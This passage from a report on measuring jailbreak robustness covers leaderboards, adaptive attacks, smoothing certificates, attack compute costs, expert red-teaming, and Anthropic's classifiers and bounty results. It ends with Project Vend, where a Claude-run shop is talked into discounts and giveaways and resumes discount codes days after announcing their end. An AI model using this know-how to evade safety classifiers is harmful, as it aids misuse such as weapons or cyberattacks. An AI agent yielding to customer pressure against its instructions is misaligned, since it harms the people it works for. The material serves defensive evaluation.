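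A test from July 2026 shows how much results can depend on the way testers search for jailbreaks. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and tried 1,500 combinations on each of four leading models, 1,000 assembled at random and 500 guided by experts. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cyberattacks. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 (6.3% of attempts) and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (1.8%). The expert-guided search found 385 for Grok (77%) and 231 for Gemini (46%).

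FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but other testers found some for GPT-5.6 Sol. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions one that got the model to help with cyberattacks. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI reported that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI says it countered the specific attacks reported to it, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

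OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that seeing no failures in tests of whether its next model behaves as intended "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Average rates and repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An attack that works only 0.1% of the time therefore has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries, and a 95% chance in 3,000.

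The 63% assumes that every request has the same chance of success. An average of 0.1% could also mean that 1 request in 1,000 always gets a harmful answer and the others never do. The share of requests that get a harmful answer within 1,000 tries would then still be 0.1%. So this share could be anywhere from 0.1% to 63% for the same average, and an attacker who learns from each failure could exceed 63%. A tester can narrow this range by trying each request many times instead of once.

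Professional testers repeat their attempts. The Indian Express article *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes experts at the AI Security Institute who asked a chatbot for instructions for a biological weapon. When it refused, they had a program send it thousands of questions and prompts, and it eventually complied.

Developers often report a single average over a fixed set of tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if the other 8.5% were each attempt's chance of getting past the model, an attacker who made 20 attempts would get past it at least once 83% of the time, unless safeguards outside the model stopped them.

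Reporting success within a stated number of attempts is more informative. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, does this for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers given 15 attempts compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. More attempts could raise even the lower figure. If each attempt had the same, independent chance of success, 1,000 attempts would compromise Gemini 4 Argon about 79% of the time.

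### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave their attacker full access to the model and the defence, because an attacker who knows less should not do better. They tested three open models on 50 harmful requests. Four of the defences were deterministic, meaning they treat the same message the same way every time. These included a filter for unnatural text and extra safety instructions in the prompt. The attack succeeded on all 50 requests in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and deterministic defence, and on 49 in the other.

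How the researchers ran the attack greatly affected its success rate. On Llama-3-8B with the text filter, the attack succeeded on 88% of requests when they optimised it against the model and filter together, but on 8% when they optimised it against the model alone. A mismatch in how the software split the text into tokens reduced the rate to 9.3%. Allowing up to 500 search steps instead of 100 raised it from 88% to 99.3%. A developer who had tried only the attack optimised against the model alone could have reported in good faith that the filter stopped 92% of attacks.

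The near-zero robustness result is somewhat uncertain because Chen and colleagues measured it with a program that looked for the wording of a refusal. The program counted any reply without that wording as a failure, even if the reply was useless to an attacker. Chen and colleagues also point out that these defences may still be useful in practice, since most attackers cannot see inside the system.

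In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks got past all 12 of the recently published defences they examined, although the defences' original tests had found almost no successful attacks (recounted in Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, *Risk Under Pressure*, 2026).

Chen and colleagues also tested three defences that randomly alter each message before a model reads it. The same attack failed on 62% to 88% of requests. The researchers think these figures are too high, because the attacker could add 20 tokens to a request. That is enough to make a harmful question look like a request to explain why something is dangerous, which should often fool a detector. They suspect that the randomness hindered the attack's search, which improves a message by comparing small changes to it. Random alterations make it hard to tell which change helped. Better attacks might find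 the missed failures, but nobody knows how many there are, so the researchers looked for a lower bound.

### Randomised smoothing

The lower bound comes from a method called randomised smoothing, which researchers first developed for image classifiers. Let $f(z)$ be a detector's score for a message $z$, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. The smoothed detector makes many randomly altered copies of the message $x$ and averages the scores:

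$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z|x)}\big[f(z)\big]$$

It blocks the message if $g(x)$ is at least some threshold $\tau$. If an attacker changes only a few tokens, the original and the changed message produce many of the same copies, which limits how far the average can fall.

The simplest way to alter a message is to hide each token with probability $\beta$. Suppose the attacker has changed $d$ tokens. With probability $\beta^d$, all of them are hidden, and the copy is one that the original message could equally well have produced. In every other case, assume the worst, which is that the detector would have flagged the copy of the original and misses the copy of the attacked message. The average can then fall by at most the probability of those cases:

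$$g(x_{\text{adv}})\;\ge\;g(x)-(1-\beta^d)$$

For example, suppose the smoothed detector gives a harmful request a score of 0.99 and blocks anything above 0.5. The number of changed tokens that the certificate can cover depends on how much of the message the defence hides:

| Share of tokens hidden | Tokens left of 20, on average | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | 3 |
| 90% | 2 | 6 |
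| 95% | 1 | 13 |

The certificate can cover many changes only if nearly all the tokens are hidden, but a detector that sees two tokens out of 20 is unlikely to recognise 99% of harmful requests. If it scored 0.8 with 90% of tokens hidden, the certificate would cover three changes instead of six.

For other kinds of random alteration, working out the largest possible fall is harder. Chen and colleagues treat it as a knapsack problem, the classic puzzle of choosing which items to pack when each has a weight and a value. Every possible altered copy $z$ is an item. Its weight is $p(z|x)$, the probability that the original message produces it, and its value is $p(z|x_{\text{adv}})$, the probability that the attacked message does. The copies that the detector flags must weigh $g(x)$ in total, since that is the score on the original message. The worst detector consistent with this score flags the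 copies that are common for the original and rare for the attacked message. A solver can therefore sort the copies by

$$\frac{p(z|x_{\text{adv}})}{p(z|x)}$$

and take them in order, lowest first, until their weight reaches $g(x)$. The total value of the chosen copies is the lowest score the attacked message could have.

The solver may take a fraction of the last copy if the detector can give scores between 0 and 1, but it must take whole copies if the detector can answer only yes or no. Requiring whole copies can give a better bound but may take far longer to compute, so the experiments used the fractional version. With hidden tokens, the ratio is always 0 or 1, and the calculation reduces to the formula above.

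The bound is the strongest that can be proved from $g(x)$ alone for a detector with scores between 0 and 1, because the solver constructs a possible detector that does exactly as badly as the bound allows. A stronger bound would require more information about the detector, such as how quickly its score can change.

### What the certificate covers

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o as a detector and replaced tokens at random instead of hiding them, which they prove is at least as good. They certified the detector against an average of 2.02 changed tokens per request. With a Llama-3-8B detector and an attacker who could change only a section at the end of the message, the average was 6.41.

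With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 1.9 trillion ways to replace exactly two tokens in a 20-token message, more than anyone could test. But a person who rewords a request, puts it into the past tense or translates it will usually change more than two tokens, and the certificate then guarantees nothing. The suffixes in the attack experiments had 20 tokens, well beyond the average of 6.41. The true robustness of randomised defences against such suffixes is therefore unknown, except that it is below the attack's figure.

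The certificate also covers only the detector's score, not whether the detector was right about the original message or whether the model would give a safe answer if the detector failed. Chen and colleagues describe how to certify the model's answers instead, using a judge that scores each answer as safe or unsafe, but they expect such certificates to be hard to obtain in practice. One could also certify that a model does not begin its reply with "sure", an opening that many attacks are designed to produce, but an attacker could aim for a different opening.

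The calculation does not account for the effect on ordinary users. In the example with 90% of tokens hidden, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 would increase the number of changes covered from 6 to 20, but the system would then also block a harmless message if a tenth of its altered copies looked suspicious. A certificate, like an attack success rate, is useful only alongside a measure of over-refusal.

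The guarantee applies to the average score over many random copies of a message, so the service has to run the detector many times on each message. In the example, an attacked message with six changes, the limit, may score as low as 0.52. If the service saved money by checking only one random copy, it could miss the attack 48% of the time, and an attacker would then have an 86% chance of getting through within three tries.

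### The cost of an attack in computing

If a determined attacker can break nearly every system, how much effort it takes is more informative than whether it can be done. Security engineers call this effort the "work factor". In a June 2026 study, Ehghaghi and colleagues apply the idea to language models. They compare a model that complies with a harmful request at once with one that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. Both have an attack success rate of 100% after ten queries, but the second takes about ten times as much effort to break.

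They measure effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. A model with $N$ parameters needs about $2NL$ of them to process $L$ tokens. For each query budget $\lambda$, they calculate the share of requests broken within $\lambda$ queries, $\hat R(\lambda)$, and the average computing spent on each request, $\bar C(\lambda)$. Plotting one against the other gives a risk-compute curve. A simple summary of the curve is the computing needed to break half the requests:

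$$C_{@0.5}=\min_\lambda\big\{\bar C(\lambda):\hat R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\big\}$$

Some attacks never succeed on half the requests, so the researchers also calculate the average height of the curve per unit of computing. In one case, neither GCG nor PAIR succeeded on half, but PAIR produced seven times as much risk as GCG with the same amount of computing.

The next table gives their results on JailbreakBench, a collection of 100 harmful requests, for three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. Compute is in trillions of FLOPs. The template attack inserts each request into prewritten text.

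| Attack | Cost to break half, 0.5B | Cost, 3B | Cost, 7B | Broken in ten queries, 0.5B | Broken in ten queries, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 24.3 | 196.6 | 482.0 | 98% | 67% |
| PAIR | 18.2 | 36.7 | 48.3 | 99% | 94% |
| Templates | 8.5 | 14.9 | 23.2 | 100% | 93% |

Moving from a model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion multiplied the resources needed for a GCG attack by 19.8, but those needed for a template attack by only 2.7. On HarmBench, the factors were 20 and 2.8. An attacker can choose the method that takes the fewest resources, so the smaller increase is the better guide to how much protection the larger model offers.

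Much of the increase for GCG also comes from model size rather than better refusals. The largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest, so an attacker who has to run it needs about 15 times as much computation for each step, even if its refusals are no harder to overcome. When someone attacks a hosted chatbot, the company covers the cost of running the model and the attacker pays only for access. GCG also takes little computation in absolute terms. Running it on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or about one to three minutes per request.

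Attackers can sometimes avoid optimising against the target model itself. Ehghaghi and colleagues used GCG to optimise an attack on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, then tried the resulting text on the larger Qwen3-8B. It succeeded on 15% of requests in HarmBench and 6% in JailbreakBench. More computing barely helped after the first few steps, so the method needed little computing but had limited success.

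The average effort needed to break a model can hide categories of harm where it is much easier to break. For a safety-trained version of Qwen3-4B, getting the model to comply with half the requests took about five times as much effort in the hardest category as in the easiest. Harassment was among the hardest categories and cybercrime among the easiest, and the model's resistance to writing insults does not hinder someone who wants help breaking into a computer.

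The study is limited because it included no attacks adapted to a defence and relied on a small language model as the judge. In one example, PAIR started with a request about downloading pirated files without getting caught. By the tenth attempt, this had become a question about downloading open-source software, and the judge counted the harmless answer as a success. The judge saw only the rewritten request, so it could not detect that the request had drifted from the original. The attack success rates reported for PAIR may therefore be too high, and the reported effort too low.

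### Expert hours and dollars

The UK AI Security Institute measures how hard a commercial model is to break by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, also reports that jailbreaks for misuse of biology took 5 hours to find, while those for other harmful content took 10 minutes. The team broke every system it tested. Scores on tests of general capability did little to predict how hard a model would be to break, and Davies attributes the progress to engineering work on safeguards.

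The institute's latest published time appears to be six hours, for a universal jailbreak of the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version.

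Six hours is the result of one search, and another might have been much quicker or slower. If the chance of success were the same in every hour, a six-hour result would be consistent with an average anywhere from about 1.6 to 237 hours. The time also depends on the experts' skill, their tools and what they know from earlier attacks. As with the ring attack in Go, it measures only the effort of discovering an attack, not of copying it.

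FAR.AI instead reports costs in dollars. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI spent over $14,200 on each of the other two models without finding one. It concludes that a jailbreak for these models costs more than that, but this bound is approximate and applies only to its own method. If every dollar had the same chance of success, a search of this size would still fail 5% of the time even if the average cost of finding a jailbreak were only $4,700.

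Dollar costs are most useful for comparing models under the same attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that developers had mostly compared each model with their own previous one, so their reports didn't show whose safeguards were stronger. Comparing different developers' models matters because an attacker can try another model if one refuses.

### Rating a jailbreak

Testers who have found a jailbreak also need to know how urgent it is. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework for this purpose. It covers only jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards, according to Kumari, in *Explained*. Evaluators give each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the two ends of each scale:

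| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs a skilled person to guide it | A novice can run it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

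Capability gain and scope measure severity, and the two ease scores measure likelihood. Evaluators add up the scores to reach a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the rating in either direction. A jailbreak that scores 0 can still be harmful, but the developer should deal with it through its ordinary policies and security procedures.

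The baseline for capability gain is whatever attackers can already get elsewhere, so it rises as other models and tools improve. If a jailbreak gets a model to help overload a website with traffic, it scores 0 unless the help is better than what attackers can already buy. The same jailbreak could score 3 one year and 0 two years later because a less protected model has caught up, even though the safeguard is just as broken.

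The ease of discovery can change much faster, since a technique that took a specialist team weeks to find gets a rating of 3 as soon as somebody posts it online. A developer who uses the ratings to decide what to fix first would need to update them after every leak.

Anthropic had already published a draft with similar measures and a moving baseline in July 2026. The Forum's Version 1.0 is also a draft, open for comment until December 21, 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then. The ratings apply only to jailbreaks that people have found and reported, so a model may have no critical ratings simply because few people have looked for jailbreaks in it.

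## Adversarial tests and traffic data: classifiers around the model

Training a model to resist jailbreaks often also made it refuse more requests that were safe. A developer can instead leave the model largely unchanged and add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that reads the exchange with a user and can stop it. Since 2025, Anthropic has used such classifiers against a narrow set of severe harms, mainly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has published the results of attacks on them and some figures from its real traffic.

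The approach is practical because its scope is narrow. A classifier that detects only weapons content can be set very cautiously without affecting someone who wants a refund, because weapons and related subjects come up in few ordinary exchanges. In effect, the designer applies something close to maximin to a few topics and expected value to everything else.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for using classifiers outside the model. When they fine-tuned a model on successful attacks, the improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings, for instance from ordinary text to computer code. A separate classifier is also easier to update, because the developer can retrain it without changing the main model.

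Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks because someone without scientific training would need detailed, dependable answers to many questions in a row. Suppose a process has ten steps that each require a detailed answer, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting one at each step. If the steps are independent, the attacker gets all ten answers only 0.6% of the time ($0.6^{10}$). Sharma and colleagues use a similar model, which they call illustrative, with 60% as the figure for their most successful tester. Real attackers can retry a failed step or look up the answer elsewhere.

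### The 2025 classifiers

The word "constitutional" refers to a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content, not to the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The rules permit explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes prompts and answers for every category. The researchers then translate and reword these examples, rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, and train the classifiers on the results.

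One classifier checks the user's prompt. Another checks the answer as the model writes it, estimating after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer. The user can therefore start reading immediately, but the classifier has to assess the answer before it is complete.

Anthropic tested a prototype through a bounty programme that offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. It invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part. Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours on the task. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

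However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons alone, which increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. They tested this version with automated attacks, which succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The system that went through thousands of hours of human testing is therefore not the one with the low refusal rate. The 0.38-point increase is also a rough figure, since it amounts to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the research, reports that the increase was not statistically significant.

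The software developer Simon Willison objected to the bounty's definition of success, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Nine of the reports answered more than six questions at the half-detail standard. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because long answers could earn points for material that would not help an attacker much.

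In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get a model guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the test. Nobody got the model to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. If Anthropic had stopped after five days, it would have reported another test with no universal jailbreak.

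### Reading the prompt and the answer together

Further testing exposed a weakness in this design. The classifier that checked answers was not given the prompt, so it could miss answers that look harmless on their own but dangerous alongside the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt and then checks the answer in the context of the prompt.

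The researchers set both systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This makes the comparison fairer, because any classifier can catch more attacks by refusing more. Testers found high-risk vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier less than half as often per query as in the older system. But the exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run, because it used a larger model to read the answers.

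### The cost of a cascade

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues screen every exchange with a lighter classifier and pass the suspicious ones to the full classifier, which makes the decision. Many false alarms are acceptable at the screening stage because each one leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

The screen cost about a third as much per exchange as the full classifier, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. If checking one exchange with the full classifier costs 1, the average cost of the cascade is

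$$\tfrac13+0.10\times 1\approx 0.433$$

The screen accounts for $0.333/0.433$, or 77%, of this total. Even if it passed on no exchanges, the total would fall by only 23%, so a developer who wants a larger reduction needs to reduce the screen's own contribution.

The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The screen accounted for only part of this reduction, since an updated full classifier and more efficient software would have cut compute to about a third without it.

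A cascade cannot catch an attack that its screen misses. If the screen sends 98% of attacks to the full classifier, which stops 95% of those, the system stops about 93% of all attacks. If the screen sends only 80%, the system stops 76%, and even a perfect full classifier could not raise that above 80%. Cunningham and colleagues set the screen's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of their stored attacks, but new attacks may look different.

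### Probes on the model's activations

A language model already computes thousands of activations for each token it reads or writes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$z_t=W^\top\psi_t+b$$

Here $\psi_t$ contains the activations at token $t$, and $W$ and $b$ come from training. A high $z_t$ means the exchange looks harmful at that point. The calculation adds little computation because the model has already produced the activations. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

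Training a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs, and ordinary training would push the probe to treat those as suspicious. The researchers therefore average the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word cannot trigger an alarm, and weight the loss at each position by

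$$w_t\propto e^{\bar z_t/\tau}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ is a constant. In a harmless exchange, the positions with the highest scores are the worst mistakes, so training concentrates on them, much as KL-based DRO gives extra weight to high losses. In a harmful exchange, the weighting has the opposite effect. The probe needs to recognise only the most clearly harmful passage, and it pays almost no penalty for treating the opening as harmless.

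The best probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks in about 7,000 stored exchanges from human testers. This was nearly as good as the full classifier, but the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often. Together, the two did better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. However, the attacks were old, and their writers had not been trying to get past this probe.

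The final system uses the probe as the screen. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier, and the decision on those exchanges depends on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the full classifier. Since the probe needs almost no extra computation, the average computation is about 0.055 on the scale used above, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.433. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts it at about 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

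### What the testers found

Cunningham and colleagues tested each version through bounty programmes that paid up to $25,000 or $35,000. Testers had to find one method that got detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Computing cost | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Real traffic refused |
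|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, two classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because it depends on very few discoveries. If each query had the same independent chance of success, one discovery in 198,000 queries would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, the top of which is worse than the earlier design's 0.0187. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the earlier design, a difference at least this favourable would occur less than 5% of the time. The evidence that reading both sides of the exchange helps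 is fairly good, but the evidence that the final system is more robust than the cascade is weak.

The rate per query also depends on how testers work. A tester who runs a script can add thousands of failed queries, which lowers the rate even though the system is no harder to break. The rules also changed between programmes. For the cascade and the final system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers practice questions with marking guides, and shifted the rewards towards attacks that worked on more questions.

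The times to discovery are also hard to interpret. Testers found four attacks that worked on all eight questions against the earlier design, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. They found one such attack against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none against the cascade or the final system. The cascade's five lesser vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours to find, and the final system's single vulnerability took 30 hours. Testers spent an estimated total of 1,736 hours on the final system.

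Some attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of the questions correctly on a difficult science test without any attack, but its score fell to 32% and 49% under two kinds of attack that had got past the earlier classifiers. An attacker who got through might therefore receive worse advice, but the gap between the two lower scores suggests that other attacks could weaken the model less.

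### Testers outside the bounty programme

The bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for the cascade in 569,000 queries, but a footnote in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues reports that expert testers outside the bounty programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty hunters' failure to find one for the final system is therefore also weak evidence that none exists.

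Government testers had reached similar results with earlier versions. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found several universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. Anthropic had given these testers much more help than an ordinary attacker would get, including the classifiers' scores, internal documents and versions of the model without safeguards. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

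Bounty hunters may be more or less successful than real attackers. Anthropic chose the participants in its first programme partly for their ethical judgement, and they had little reason to improve an attack after it qualified for payment. A hostile government could spend far more than $35,000 on an attack and would not report what it found. But participants in the public test could check their answers with an automated grader, while a real attacker without scientific training would have to try the instructions to see if they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the week of the public test. In normal use, it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them.

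Anthropic designed the bounty programmes, chose the questions and published the results. It had good reason to look for weaknesses before attackers did, but it also had an interest in showing that its safeguards worked. The outside tests only partly reduce this concern, because much of the public account of them also comes from Anthropic.

The results also apply only to the topics the classifiers cover. Davies found that attackers may need hours to get a model to comply with requests about biological misuse, but only minutes on other subjects. If a shop built its refund assistant on such a model, the classifiers would not protect it against a customer who exaggerates the damage to a kettle.

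### Most flags are false alarms

The final system flagged 0.05% of queries during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. Anthropic measured this in a "shadow deployment", running the new classifiers on real traffic without letting them affect the replies. In the newer paper's comparison, the earlier design refused 0.073% of real traffic, so the improvement was about a third. The final system refused slightly more than the two versions just before it. Anthropic describes the result as an 87% improvement, but that is relative to the 0.38% figure from 2025, which came from a different set of classifiers and a small sample.

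A low flag rate does not mean that most flags are correct. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are attacks. Its classifier flags 5,000 exchanges, or 0.05%, and catches 95% of the attacks. The share of flags that are attacks is

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.95\times100}{5{,}000}=1.9\%$$

The other 4,905 flags are false alarms. They outnumber real attacks because attacks are so rare. Catching every attack would raise the share of flags that are attacks only to 2%, but cutting false alarms by 90% would raise it to about 16%.

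Whether 1.9% is acceptable depends on what the service does after a flag. It blocks about 52 ordinary exchanges for each attack it stops. If it only blocks the reply, this is worthwhile on average as long as stopping one attack prevents at least 52 times as much harm as one mistaken refusal causes, which is easy to believe for biological weapons. If it closed accounts after a single flag, 98% of the closures would be mistaken. Repeated flags are stronger evidence, though a biologist who asks about similar subjects every day may also collect several.

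The average also doesn't show which exchanges produce the false alarms. If all 4,905 came from the 1% of exchanges that concern biology or chemistry, the classifier would wrongly block about 1 in 20 of those. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals for chemistry questions than for traffic in general, so scientists could complain often even if the overall refusal rate is 0.05%.

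### A gap of eleven months

A classifier can also fail because it is switched off. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's August 2026 disclosure that its biological classifiers had not covered the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* traces the gap to an internal setting that turned off both the blocking and the record of alerts. About 50,000 contractors used these platforms, and many of the firms that recruited them had no checks that could stop even an unsophisticated malicious applicant.

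Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the exchanges for high-risk biological content. The model flagged 1,197 of about 133 million, or 1 in 111,000. Anthropic's own staff had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from safety tests. People read those 62 and found no clear case of malicious use, though a handful of the conversations might have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

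This is a real example of the base-rate problem, since the scan flagged very little and still produced no confirmed attack. The result does not rule out misuse, because people reviewed only a small selection of the exchanges and the scan could have missed others. It also does not show how common attacks are among the public, who are not paid to test the model. Anthropic nevertheless raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible", partly because it thought similar undiscovered problems had become more likely.

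The bounty programmes could not have revealed this gap, because they tested a system with its classifiers running. The first programme did expose a smaller fault of the same kind. A software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made one report appear to contain a universal jailbreak. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues recommend testing the whole system.

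### Wider margins and softer responses

Anthropic has since extended its classifiers to cyberattacks. The classifiers block some harmless or low-risk requests so that fewer harmful ones get through, and Anthropic calls this band of blocked requests a "safety margin". It made the margin wider for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for earlier models. A wider margin works like a larger uncertainty set, giving more protection but causing more refusals.

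When Fable 5's biology classifier flags a question, the system can switch to a less capable model instead of refusing. If the full answer is worth 1 to an ordinary user and the weaker model's answer is worth 0.8, that user loses 0.2 from a false alarm instead of 1. An attacker gets only what the weaker model can provide. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update in August reduced these switches by about 85% in the company's own tests.

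Anthropic chose a wide margin for cyber requests to Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, because the model was better at such tasks. It expected fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch but more than Claude Opus 5 has, and it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. FAR.AI's search in July had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. But people do not always agree on what counts as a jailbreak. Soon after Fable 5's launch, an outside hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic rejected the claim.

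## Simulations and case reports: agents that deal with self-interested customers

Many partly opposed users are customers who want the service but also a discount, a refund or an exception to the rules. Asking for 25% off isn't dangerous, and sometimes the agent should agree. The evidence on how AI agents handle such customers comes mainly from one small shop and simulations.

### A shop run by a language model

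In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, told the agent to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. People from Andon Labs did the physical work.

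The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests to explain how to make harmful substances, but it was much worse at holding its prices. Customers talked it into issuing many discount codes, and others used those codes to lower their own quoted prices. It gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where nearly every customer was staff, the agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

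Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to grant such requests. But some losses had little to do with pressure from customers. The shop's value fell most steeply after the agent bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below cost, because it had quoted prices without research. The agent also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15. The shop's accounts therefore don't show how much customers gained by bargaining.

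### What changed in the second phase

*Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Anthropic switched the agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item, and it could collect payment before placing an order. Its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. It still had no way to pay suppliers, so a person had to approve each purchase. Anthropic also added a second agent as "CEO" to set sales targets and rule on financial decisions.

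Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. After the CEO agent was added, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The CEO refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Some of these customers may have deserved leniency, but both agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic found that they had many of the same blind spots.

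A shop can grant far fewer discounts and still spend as much on concessions if it gives more refunds. Suppose it sells $10 items and grants 100 discounts of 25% and 10 full refunds, which cost it $350 in total. If discounts fall to 20 and refunds rise to 30, the total is still $350. Anthropic did not publish the figures needed to calculate this for its own shop.

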